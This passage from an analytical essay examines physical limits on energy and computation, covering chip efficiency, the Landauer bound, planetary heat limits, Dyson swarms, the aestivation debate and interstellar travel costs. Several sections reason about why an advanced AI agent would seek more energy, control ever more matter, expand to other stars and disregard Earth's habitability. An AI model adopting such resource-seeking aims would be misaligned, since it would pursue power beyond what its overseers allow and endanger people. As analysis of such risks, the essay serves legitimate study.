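| Dago and colleagues | Cantilever | About 0.65 s | 0.70kT | 1.0 |
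| Barros and colleagues | Cantilever | 18 ms | About 0.9kT (fitted to simulations) | 1.3 |
| Shimizu and colleagues | Silicon DRAM cell | Effectively unlimited | About 4.3kT | 6 |
| Fridman and colleagues | Vortex at 4.2 K | Microseconds | About 3.5kT (simulated) | 5 |

These figures leave out the energy used by the apparatus. Jun and colleagues lit their particle with a 5-milliwatt laser, which emits 0.075 joules in 15 seconds, more than 10¹⁹ times the Landauer bound. Excluding that energy is fair when testing a law about the particle, but a working computer has to power all of its parts.

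### Energy per operation in AI chips

The usual measure of an AI chip's work is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia rates its B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts. That is 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, nearly 80 million times the Landauer bound. With less precise four-bit numbers, the rating doubles to 9 × 10¹² operations per joule. Nvidia presented its next generation, Rubin, in January 2026 and rates it at 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. At a reported power of around 2 kilowatts, that would be 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. These are the maker's peak ratings, and large training runs often reach only a third to a half of a chip's rated speed.

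Individual switches are much closer to the bound than the chip as a whole. Jun and colleagues put the energy of an elementary switching operation at about 1,000kT, so one eight-bit operation on a B200 takes as much energy as 50,000 of them. A circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers needs only several hundred logic gates. Much of the remaining energy goes into charging wires, reading memory and synchronizing the parts.

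Moving a bit takes more energy the further it has to go. The following figures are in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules):

| Path | Energy per bit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One millimetre of wire on a chip | About 0.1 pJ | Estimated from capacitance and voltage |
| Short link between two chips in one module | 1.3 pJ | Nvidia's figure for its own link |
| Memory stacked beside the processor | About 4 pJ | Nvidia engineers' 2017 figure for an earlier generation |
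| Network port with optics built into the switch | 5.6 pJ | Nvidia, 2025: 9 watts for 1.6 terabits per second |
| Network port with plug-in optics | 19 pJ | Nvidia, 2025: 30 watts for 1.6 terabits per second |

The share of energy spent on moving data depends on how often a chip reuses what it fetches. Fetching an eight-bit weight from memory takes about 32 picojoules. (A weight is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model.) Using it for one multiplication and one addition takes about 0.44 picojoules in total at the chip's rated efficiency. If the chip serves one user at a time, fetching accounts for almost 99% of this energy. If it applies each fetched weight to 73 users' requests together, fetching accounts for half. The real share spent on moving data is higher, because the 0.44 picojoules includes moving data through wires inside the chip. These percentages are estimates from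 makers' figures, not measurements of a running data centre.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

How much more efficient could chips become? Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the gap at about six and a half orders of magnitude. The calculation runs as follows:

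1. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. This is a derived coefficient.
2. An eight-bit operation takes in two numbers and gives out one, so it loses eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. This is an estimated coefficient.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule. Forethought names no chip, but the figure is close to the B200's four-bit rating. It is roughly a measured coefficient, though for peak performance.
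5. The ceiling is therefore about three million times higher than present efficiency.

Using the B200's eight-bit rating, to match the eight-bit ceiling, would roughly double the gap. The second step matters more, because ten bits is about the least that the whole operation must lose, and ordinary logic loses much more since every gate overwrites its old output. Suppose a multiplier erases 300 bits and each erasure takes 45 times the bound, which is what a DRAM cell would need to keep errors to one in 10¹⁵. The ceiling then drops to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 2,600 instead of three million. Forethought itself cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of a roughly 200-fold improvement within the current way of making chips. The three-million-fold improvement would need a different kind of logic, and reversible computing could in principle go beyond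 it.

None of this gives an agent much reason to stop acquiring energy. Better chips raise v in the earlier algebra, because each joule then powers more computation. An agent with a fixed amount of computing to do could manage with less energy, but one that always has a use for more computing would value each joule more highly. Forethought also estimates that AI could use about 14 orders of magnitude more energy than it does now if it captured the Sun's whole output. By that estimate, an agent would gain far more from acquiring energy than from improving its chips.

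### The dispute about wires

Forethought's ceiling is based only on the energy needed to erase bits. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, argued in a 2022 essay that wires set a much closer limit. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must reliably pass a bit from one to the next. If each tile used only the minimum energy set by the Landauer bound, a millimetre of wire would use 0.003 picojoules per bit. Allowing 30 times as much for reliability raises that to about 0.09 picojoules, very close to what real wires use. Cannell concluded that the wiring in conventional chips can't become much more efficient, and that the brain is already close to the limits for a machine of its kind. If he is right, an AI could not quickly redesign its hardware to be vastly more efficient than a brain.

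Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied in 2023 that the agreement with real wires is a coincidence. A change in voltage travels down a wire as an electromagnetic wave, not by electrons passing a bit from tile to tile, and the energy goes into charging the wire. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V and discharging it again dissipates CV², a formula that includes neither the temperature nor the size of a tile. A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads, so charging it to 0.7 volts and discharging it dissipates about 0.1 picojoules.

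Lowering the voltage to 10 millivolts would cut the energy to about one five-thousandth, and the signal would still be about 70 times stronger than the thermal noise on such a wire, which is only about 0.14 millivolts. But room-temperature transistors do not switch cleanly at 10 millivolts, and the amplifiers needed to read such weak signals also use energy. Cannell's conclusion is therefore reasonable as a forecast for ordinary chips, but the physics he gives for it doesn't establish a limit.

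Optical links are another way to reduce the energy used in moving bits over long distances. An optical port uses 5.6 picojoules per bit, as much as 56 millimetres of chip wire, but most of that goes into converting the signal, so a longer fibre adds little. The energy needed to move a bit therefore rises with distance on a chip, but hardly at all across a data centre. Cannell replies that optical links and thick cables take up far more room than a densely packed chip or brain can spare, which leaves a trade-off between energy and space.

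### Reversible and thermodynamic chips

The best evidence that a bit can travel on less energy than Cannell's tiles would require comes from superconductors. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, built a ring of 256 superconducting junctions 50 micrometres apart and sent vortices round it. They found the energy per hop by multiplying current by voltage and dividing by the number of hops per second. This energy stayed below the Landauer bound at 4.2 K at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. A row of one-nanometre tiles, each using the bound, would have needed 50,000 times the bound to cover the same 50 micrometres. The strip is 4 micrometres wide, however, so Cannell's point about space still stands.

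This is hardware, not simulation, but it moves information without computing with it. Tolpygo and colleagues also built a ring containing nSQUIDs, devices proposed as parts for reversible logic. That ring used at least 16 times the bound per hop, which they attribute to uneven motion and to energy barriers where the two kinds of section meet.

The plain ring experiment is compatible with Norton's argument that every completed step must generate about 3k of entropy, if a full circuit counts as one long step, much like Bennett's Brownian computer. The ring dissipates less than 0.69kT per hop, which would be too little if each hop were a completed step, but the vortex does not have to stop and settle at each junction. The bound per hop allows a full circuit of 256 hops to dissipate up to 177kT, which is more than Norton's minimum.

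An older experiment tested single operations at very low speed. According to the review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30kT dissipated only 0.01kT, while irreversible operations dissipated far more than the Landauer bound. Recovering energy in a full silicon chip is much harder. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recycles part of the energy in its circuits, reducing energy use by less than a factor of two. Nobody has demonstrated a chip that computes at a useful speed while dissipating less than the Landauer bound per operation.

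Ordinary chips use high voltages to overcome thermal noise, whereas thermodynamic chips use the noise to draw random samples, which many AI methods need. Normal Computing built a circuit board of eight connected noisy circuits and used it to sample from probability distributions and invert small matrices. In October 2025, Extropic reported that its design could generate simple pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. That figure comes from simulations and a model of the circuit's energy use. Extropic had built small prototypes of the random-number circuits, but no full-scale chip had done the task. Even if a large chip matches the estimate, the savings would be for a small image model and might not extend to the models that use most of the energy.

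### Does energy use rule out superintelligence?

In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Stiefel and Coggan argue that semiconductor computers use too much energy for superintelligence to emerge in the foreseeable future. They reason that a superintelligence would have to be more capable than a brain while running on hardware that is orders of magnitude less efficient. It would also have to outdo a large population, not just one person, which multiplies the energy required. They conclude that it would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than industrial society has available, though they suggest that imitating biology might get around this limit.

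The result depends on how much computing it takes to match a brain, which nobody has measured. Estimates commonly run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the B200's eight-bit rating, those speeds would take between 2 watts and 22 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for the brain. Even at the top of the range, the 55 gigawatts that data centres used on average in 2025 could run about 2.5 million brain equivalents, or perhaps a million at realistic chip speeds. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion requires a much higher figure, such as the computing needed to simulate a brain's cells in detail, which AI systems don't have to do.

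Multiplying by a population also overstates the energy needed for learning, because a company can train a model once and run many copies, while each person has to learn separately. Forethought puts a human's lifetime learning at about 10²⁴ operations and considers a future training run of 10²⁹ operations. At 10¹³ operations per joule, that run would take 10¹⁶ joules, or 2.8 terawatt-hours. This is around half a million times the energy a brain uses in 30 years, but only 0.6% of the electricity data centres used in 2025.

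Chips and software have both become more efficient since the paper appeared. The B200 performs about 1.6 times as many eight-bit operations per joule as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, and about three times as many if it uses four-bit numbers. Software has probably contributed more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that trend continued, the requirement would fall by a factor of more than 20 in three years.

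AI models have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and most of their work was not AI. This does not prove that a system better than people at everything would use as little energy, but it is difficult to reconcile with a hard limit that puts such systems orders of magnitude beyond the energy supply.

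Even if Stiefel and Coggan were right about the amount of energy, an advanced system held back by a shortage of electricity would have a strong reason to get more of it.

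## Heat budgets of a planet, a star and a cooling universe

Better chips let an agent compute more with each joule, but every joule still ends up as heat that the agent has to get rid of. We can use measurements of the energy flowing through the Earth and the Sun to calculate how much energy an agent could use on one planet, or around one star, before it could no longer get rid of the heat.

### One planet

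Almost all the energy people use soon becomes heat, outside computers as well as in them. A power station that burns fuel typically loses half or more of the energy as heat straight away. The electricity becomes heat later, for example when a train brakes or a wall absorbs the light from a lamp. The exceptions are small, such as the energy stored in refined metals and the radio waves that escape into space.

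Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that comes to 340 watts, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it. The remaining 238 watts, over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, add up to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is about 6,000 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. If human energy use grew by 1% a year, it would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs after

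ln(6,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 870 years.

At 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800, it would take about 440 years. The amount of sunlight has been measured, but the growth rate is assumed because nobody can measure growth over the next 870 years.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how this would affect the climate. A planet has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs and produces. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, if technology gives off x times as much heat as the planet absorbs from its star, the surface temperature in kelvin rises by a factor of (1 + x)^(1/4). Today x is about 1/6,000, which warms the Earth by a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. At x = 1, the average surface temperature would rise from 288 K to about 342 K, or 69 °C. The formula is crude but roughly agrees with a climate simulation. For the heat that the simulation projected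 for industrial regions in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds for habitability. Rapid warming of about 6 K might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42 K, water vapour would rise high enough for the planet to lose its oceans to space. If energy use grew by 1% a year from today's level, their formula implies that Earth would reach these thresholds in about 630 and 840 years. They conclude that a species whose energy use grows at this rate would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Cutting the heat to a tenth through greater efficiency would delay each threshold by only 230 years.

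They also calculate that a species on an Earth-like planet could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In their version, 10¹⁶ watts scores 1 and each tenfold increase adds 0.1, so their limit is between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ watts. This looks like a mistake, because by their own formula 10¹⁵ watts would warm the Earth by only 0.6 K. They may have taken habitable-zone limits expressed in multiples of the Earth's sunlight and treated them as watts per square metre. The 42 K threshold corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.09 on the scale. The mistake matters less for the timescale, since at 1% growth power increases a hundredfold in only about 460 years.

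Solar power adds less heat than fuel does, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight that panels use anyway. Dark panels still warm the planet somewhat by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Perfectly black panels over the whole Earth would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and warm the planet by about 27 K. Any further sunlight would have to come from mirrors or collectors in space, and all of it that people used on the ground would add heat.

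### Machines that copy themselves

Self-replicating machines could reach a planet's heat limit much sooner. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic robots turn all living matter into copies of themselves. If each robot took 100 seconds to copy itself and nothing else slowed them down, they could finish in about two hours.

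Heat would slow the robots a great deal. Freitas assumes that the chemistry involved gives off about 100 megajoules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. To avoid warming the Earth by more than about 4 °C, the robots would have to release this heat over about 20 months, at around 10¹⁶ watts. Once they reached that power limit, they could build only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling of their numbers would take twice as long as the one before.

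These figures depend heavily on an estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram by the engineer Eric Drexler, who was describing systems not designed to save energy. Drexler also thought that nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the last doubling from 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas chose 4 °C as roughly the warming that people would notice at once, since the aim was to show that defenders would have time to react. The 4 °C is not a physical limit, and robots that could work at the boiling point of water could complete the last doubling in about 12 days, even at 100 megajoules per kilogram.

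McCluskey (2000) disputed the assumption that all this heat would force the robots to run hotter. The temperature rise depends on where the heat goes. By Freitas's figures, burning the whole biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only 0.01 K if the heat spread evenly through them, but would warm the biomass by about 5,000 K if the heat stayed there. Freitas expects most of the heat to stay near the robots, because they would be touching the biomass and air conducts heat poorly.

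### Does a planet's heat limit deter expansion?

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a species whose energy use keeps growing. It can make its planet uninhabitable and die out, stop increasing its energy use, or move that use into space.

The limit restrains an agent much more strongly if the agent wants to keep the Earth alive. The 6 K threshold protects ecosystems and the 42 K threshold protects oceans, but an AI system might need neither. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, an Earth at 400 K could shed about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ watts on top of the heat from sunlight, about 30 times as much as at the 6 K threshold.

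The limit also depends on the planet's fixed surface area. In space, an agent can add radiators, and each new square kilometre sheds as much heat as the last. At 300 K, a radiator facing one way would need about 22 million square kilometres, slightly less than the area of North America, to shed 10¹⁶ watts. An agent that has reached its planet's heat limit therefore has an additional reason to expand into space.

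Moving into space would only delay the end of exponential growth. If humanity's energy use grew 1% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. After that, an agent would need other stars, and because it cannot travel faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Its energy use could therefore keep growing, but more slowly than exponentially.

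### One star

An agent using the Sun's entire output could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second at 300 K, according to the Landauer bound. At the rated efficiency of Nvidia's B200 chip, the same power would run 1.7 × 10³⁹ eight-bit operations per second.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives a more exact formula. For a swarm that captures all of a star's light, the maximum rate of bit erasures is

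r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*),

where L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the swarm's outer surface and T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a solid or liquid at the same temperature. The last factor allows for the entropy that starlight brings with it, which the swarm also has to shed. For the Sun and a swarm at 300 K, the result is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

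The formula combines a measured output with a derived limit, but it assumes perfect engines and computers that work at the Landauer bound. Reversible computing could do more operations for the same number of erasures.

The rate is proportional to L, so a second star like the Sun doubles the total. Getting twice as much computing from one star is much harder. A colder swarm can erase more bits per joule, but it needs a larger surface to radiate the same power. The following figures come from applying Wright's formula to the Sun, with distances in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun:

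| Temperature of the swarm | Distance from the Sun | Area compared with the 300 K swarm | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 1/123 | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 81 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

If mass grows in proportion to area, doubling the mass of a large swarm adds only about 20% to its computing rate, and doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. A small, hot swarm therefore does much more computing per unit of mass. The 1,000 K swarm has less than a hundredth of the mass of the 300 K one but does about a quarter as much computing.

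An agent with too little material to surround the star should place what it has closer still. Wright finds that a single collector doing mechanical work does best at about 1.6 times the star's radius from the star's centre. A collector there would be hotter than 4,500 K, which no known solid could survive, so in practice the agent should place it as close as the materials allow.

These diminishing returns, which one argument against expansion relies on, apply to adding mass around the same star. The material for one 300 K swarm could instead make 1,000 K swarms around 123 stars like the Sun, and together those swarms would do 32 times as much computing. Wright's analysis by itself favours spreading out, although moving the material to those stars would take energy.

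### Why nested shells add little

In the 1990s, the programmer Robert Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with several shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

Wright shows that the inner shells add nothing if the computers work at the Landauer bound. Leaving out the constants, a shell at temperature T₂ can erase bits at a rate of 1/T₂ − 1/T*. If there is a hotter shell inside it at T₁, the two together achieve

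(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*.

The terms with T₁ cancel, so the total depends only on how much entropy the energy gains between the star's surface and the outermost shell. If the engines that power the computers are imperfect, inner shells reduce the total.

Nested shells do help with activities that need a certain amount of energy whatever the temperature, such as running motors. The same energy can do work in one shell, leave it as heat and do work again in the next. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could do about 3.6 times as much work as the star's output would seem to allow. Wright points out that nested shells might also help computers that run far above the Landauer bound, as today's chips do. But around the Sun, the 10 K shell would have to be about fifty times as far out as Neptune.

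### Keeping a swarm in orbit

An agent might build a Dyson swarm from a dismantled planet such as Mercury. The collectors' orbits would cross unless the builders arranged them carefully. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculates how long such a swarm would last without maintenance.

If the orbits are random, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly

orbital period / (2π × fraction of the star's light blocked).

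At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a swarm of collectors that blocked all the light would have a collision time of 0.16 years (about two months), and one that blocked 1% would have a collision time of about 16 years. Collectors would collide at tens of kilometres per second, and each collision would throw out fragments fast enough to destroy others. In Lacki's simulations, this chain reaction breaks up the swarm that blocks all the light in just over two days.

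Careful builders could give each group of collectors its own circular orbit, with the tilt changing gradually from one orbit to the next. But Jupiter's gravity would noticeably disturb orbits near the Earth's within about 150,000 years and stretch steeply tilted ones into long ellipses that cross the others. Lacki expects most unmaintained swarms around stars to break up within a few million years. *Dust to Dust* (2026) gives a collision time of about a million years even for a sparse swarm of planet-sized objects at the Earth's distance, and says fragments could destroy it much sooner.

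Maintenance might not take much energy. A collector can steer by reflecting sunlight, and Lacki estimates that one with a mass of a tonne per square metre could change its speed by about 1.4 kilometres per second over 10,000 years. Correcting an orbit that has reached an eccentricity of 0.01 takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres per second. Collectors could also push off one another with tethers as they pass. Corrections would have to be continuous, because sunlight would not be enough to repair highly eccentric orbits. Repairs would lose some material, because light pressure blows the finest dust out of the system.

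Lacki finds that the planets disturb orbits least between about 0.04 and 0.2 AU from the Sun, and the 1,000 K swarm in the table would fall inside that region. But collisions there would be more violent, and light pressure would disturb thin collectors more. An agent could also remove the planets, though Lacki estimates that ejecting Jupiter would take the Sun's entire output for decades.

Maintenance reduces what an agent gains from each star, but swarms around different stars do not collide, so the hundredth swarm needs no more maintenance than the first. Maintenance would stop an agent from expanding only if it took more than the swarm produced, and Lacki's figures suggest it would take far less. It remains uncertain whether any agent could keep its machines working for millions of years.

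### Waiting for a colder universe

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that living things could think forever on a finite supply of energy. They would lower their own temperature as the universe cooled, so each thought would take less energy. If every thousand thoughts took half as much energy as the previous thousand, an infinite number would take twice as much as the first thousand. Cold objects radiate heat slowly, so Dyson's beings would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods to cool down.

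Dyson's plan requires a universe that can cool without limit. The expansion of our universe is accelerating, and theory predicts that this produces faint radiation, which sets a minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues estimate this minimum at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K and expect the background radiation to cool to that level in about 1.4 trillion years. Because of this minimum, a finite supply of energy can power only a finite number of bit erasures. The background is now at about 2.7 K, so one joule could eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should gather resources early and use them late.

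An advanced agent has to gather resources from other galaxies early because the expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies out of reach. Within roughly 100 billion years, each cluster of galaxies will be isolated. Dealing with the stars themselves is less urgent, since a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime.

The factor of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum, because a computer that uses any power becomes warmer than its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even a civilisation with a radius of 160 million light years would be at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, ten billion billion times the minimum temperature, if it used a single watt. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat cause most memory errors. At 10⁻⁸ K the gain would be a factor of about 300 million, after a wait of 270 billion years.

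Waiting also requires extreme patience. A 10³⁰-fold gain is worth a delay of 1.4 trillion years only if an agent discounts future computing by less than about one part in 20 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an agent that switched itself off would not experience the delay, and that a mature civilisation would face few dangers while it waited. They also assume that the civilisation's members would all keep to the plan and that rivals could not take its resources.

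### The reply to the waiting argument

Charles Bennett rejected the argument for waiting in a 2019 paper with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They start from the fact that erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. The energy required depends on the temperature of the cosmic background only if the entropy goes into the background, and an agent could put it into other matter.

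Any object that is not yet in equilibrium can take in more entropy. Suppose an agent has two tanks of water, one at 360 K and one at 280 K, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and releases its heat into the cooler tank. By the time both tanks reach 320 K, the machine can have erased about 1.6 × 10²⁴ bits. The background temperature does not affect this number, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Today's universe has many such temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets.

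Waiting starts to matter once everything the agent controls is at the same temperature. The only difference left is between its own warm matter and the colder background. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background is at T, the agent can erase at most

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits before the two temperatures are equal. With matter at 300 K and a background at 3 K, the expression in brackets is about 94. If the agent waits until the background has cooled to 0.3 K, it is about 992, more than ten times as much. An agent that uses the difference at 3 K, and then uses each further drop in temperature as it comes, gets almost nothing after the first round. In this situation, patience pays, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

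But Bennett and colleagues argue that an agent can put this situation off for a very long time. It can build a large, insulated box that contains only background radiation. This radiation is colder than the agent's matter, so the agent can run an engine between the two and put the entropy into the box. Because the agent controls the box, it can still reverse the process later. It can keep building boxes as long as it can find more matter. It has to release heat into the open background, and so has a reason to wait, only once it controls all the matter it can reach.

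They conclude that the cooling of the universe gives an agent another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise have little use.

Part of the original argument survives. When the background is very cold, the formula for N approaches CT_R/(kT ln 2), which is the heat in the agent's matter divided by the Landauer bound at the background temperature. Sandberg and colleagues used the same calculation for stored energy. An agent can therefore compute now, keep the resulting heat, and use it for a second, much larger computation in the far future. It would have to insulate the heat for an extremely long time, and Bennett and colleagues doubt whether that is possible. They also warn that a finite region contains a finite amount of background radiation. Neither side's model includes this limit, which could invalidate both models.

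The reply removes the reason for an advanced agent to lie dormant today, but both sides still favour gathering matter early. An agent that wants only a fixed amount of computing is an exception. Sandberg and colleagues note that at the minimum temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass alone could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe could today, so such an agent might never need to expand.

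## Calculations of the energy needed to move matter through space

The arguments for gathering matter early assume that an agent can reach it without using more energy than the matter is worth. Engineers know precisely the minimum energy needed to lift matter the first few hundred kilometres and put it into orbit. A kilogram in the orbit of the International Space Station has about 33 megajoules more energy than a kilogram on the ground, with 3.4 megajoules from its height and 29.6 megajoules from its speed of 7.7 kilometres per second. That is about 9 kilowatt-hours, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity.

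Rockets use much more energy than the minimum because they also have to lift their own fuel. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, said in 2020 that its Starship would hold 4,800 tonnes of propellant, 22% of it methane, and carry 150 tonnes to orbit, according to Freedom Bunker's *Changes Everything* (2026). Burning methane releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so each kilogram of cargo would take about 350 megajoules, eleven times the minimum.

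The price of a launch is much further from the minimum than the energy it uses. SpaceX charges small satellite operators $7,000 per kilogram for shared flights in 2026, up from $5,000 in 2019, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026). SpaceX says in its stock-market filing, *S-1/A* (2026), that it aims to cut the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram by at least 99%, to $185 or less. Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. In November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage for the first time but lost the booster, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026).

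Musk now expects propellant to cost under $500,000 a flight for more than 200 tonnes of cargo, or about $2.50 per kilogram. Today's launch prices therefore mostly reflect hardware, labour and a shortage of rockets. They are a poor guide to the limits on an agent whose machines could build and maintain other machines without people.

### Why distance hardly matters

A spacecraft coasting through a vacuum needs no engine, because nothing slows it down. The main energy requirement is the kinetic energy it needs to reach its cruising speed v:

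E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At low speeds this is very close to ½mv². The energy is 4.5 × 10¹² joules per kilogram at 1% of the speed of light, compared with the 1.4 × 10¹⁶ given earlier for 50%. It does not depend on the distance travelled. The Voyager 1 probe is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second, which takes about 145 megajoules per kilogram, little more than four times the energy of low orbit. At that speed it would take about 74,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri.

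The thin gas between the stars slows a coasting probe slightly. Suppose the probe has a mass of one tonne for each square metre of its front, and the gas contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre. Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the probe would sweep up 1.6 kilograms of gas per square metre and lose less than 0.2% of its speed. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a much harder case, a vessel 100 metres wide moving through a dense gas cloud at a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10,000, which is very close to the speed of light. Overcoming the drag would take about 10¹⁸ watts, or one part in 380 million of the Sun's output.

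Distance matters more to an agent with a deadline. To cover a distance L in a time τ, a probe has to travel at L/τ, so at speeds well below that of light it needs ½(L/τ)² joules per kilogram. This energy rises with the square of the distance only if the deadline stays fixed, and the same is true of the energy needed to move a bead through water in a finite time.

Researchers disagree about whether these amounts of energy are large. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls energy the main obstacle to interstellar travel, even for an advanced civilisation, and proposes using pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars, to accelerate probes so that the civilisation doesn't have to supply the energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls the energy negligible. Its example for 1% of the speed of light uses 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which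 is enough to accelerate a 10-kilogram probe to that speed. A square kilometre of perfect solar collectors near the Earth would gather that much energy in about nine hours.

Much of the disagreement is about which energy supply to compare the requirement with. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that moving ten billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light, with 1,000 tonnes of ship for each person, would take about 10³¹ joules. Humanity would take 16 billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, while the Sun emits it in about seven hours.

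### The rocket equation and the problem of stopping

A rocket accelerates by throwing mass backwards, and its earlier burns must also accelerate the fuel for its later ones. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, the rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. To reach 1% of the speed of light, such a rocket would need a starting mass about 10²⁹⁶ times its final mass, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

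Nuclear reactions could produce a much faster exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate exhaust speeds of 4.0% of the speed of light for nuclear fission and 8.4% for fusion. At such speeds the mass ratio takes its relativistic form,

m₀/m₁ = ((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))^(c/2u).

A launcher that stays at home, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils or a laser pushing a sail, avoids this problem because it accelerates only the probe. But nobody has built a launcher at the destination to catch the first probe. If the probe brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel all the way, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. The table applies the formula to braking from different speeds:

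| Cruising speed | Kinetic energy per kilogram | Time to travel 100 light years | Launch mass per kilogram delivered, fission braking | Launch mass per kilogram delivered, fusion braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 4.5 × 10¹² J | 10,000 years | 1.3 kg | 1.1 kg |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 1,000 years | 12.5 kg | 3.3 kg |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 200 years | 1 million kg | 670 kg |
| 80% | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ J | 125 years | 10¹² kg | 450,000 kg |

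For probes that brake using fission, traveling at 10% rather than 50% of the speed of light makes the journey five times as long but cuts the launch energy by a factor of about 2.5 million.

A probe might also brake with less fuel by using a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field pushes against the thin charged gas between the stars. By a rough calculation, a 500-tonne probe with a field 640 kilometres across would lose about 63% of its speed per light year, if the gas had one charged particle for every ten cubic centimetres. After five light years it would have slowed from half the speed of light to about 1,000 kilometres per second, and a fission rocket could remove the remaining speed with fuel equal to 9% of the probe's mass. No spacecraft has braked this way from speeds close to these, and Armstrong and Sandberg leave magnetic sails out to keep their assumptions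 cautious.

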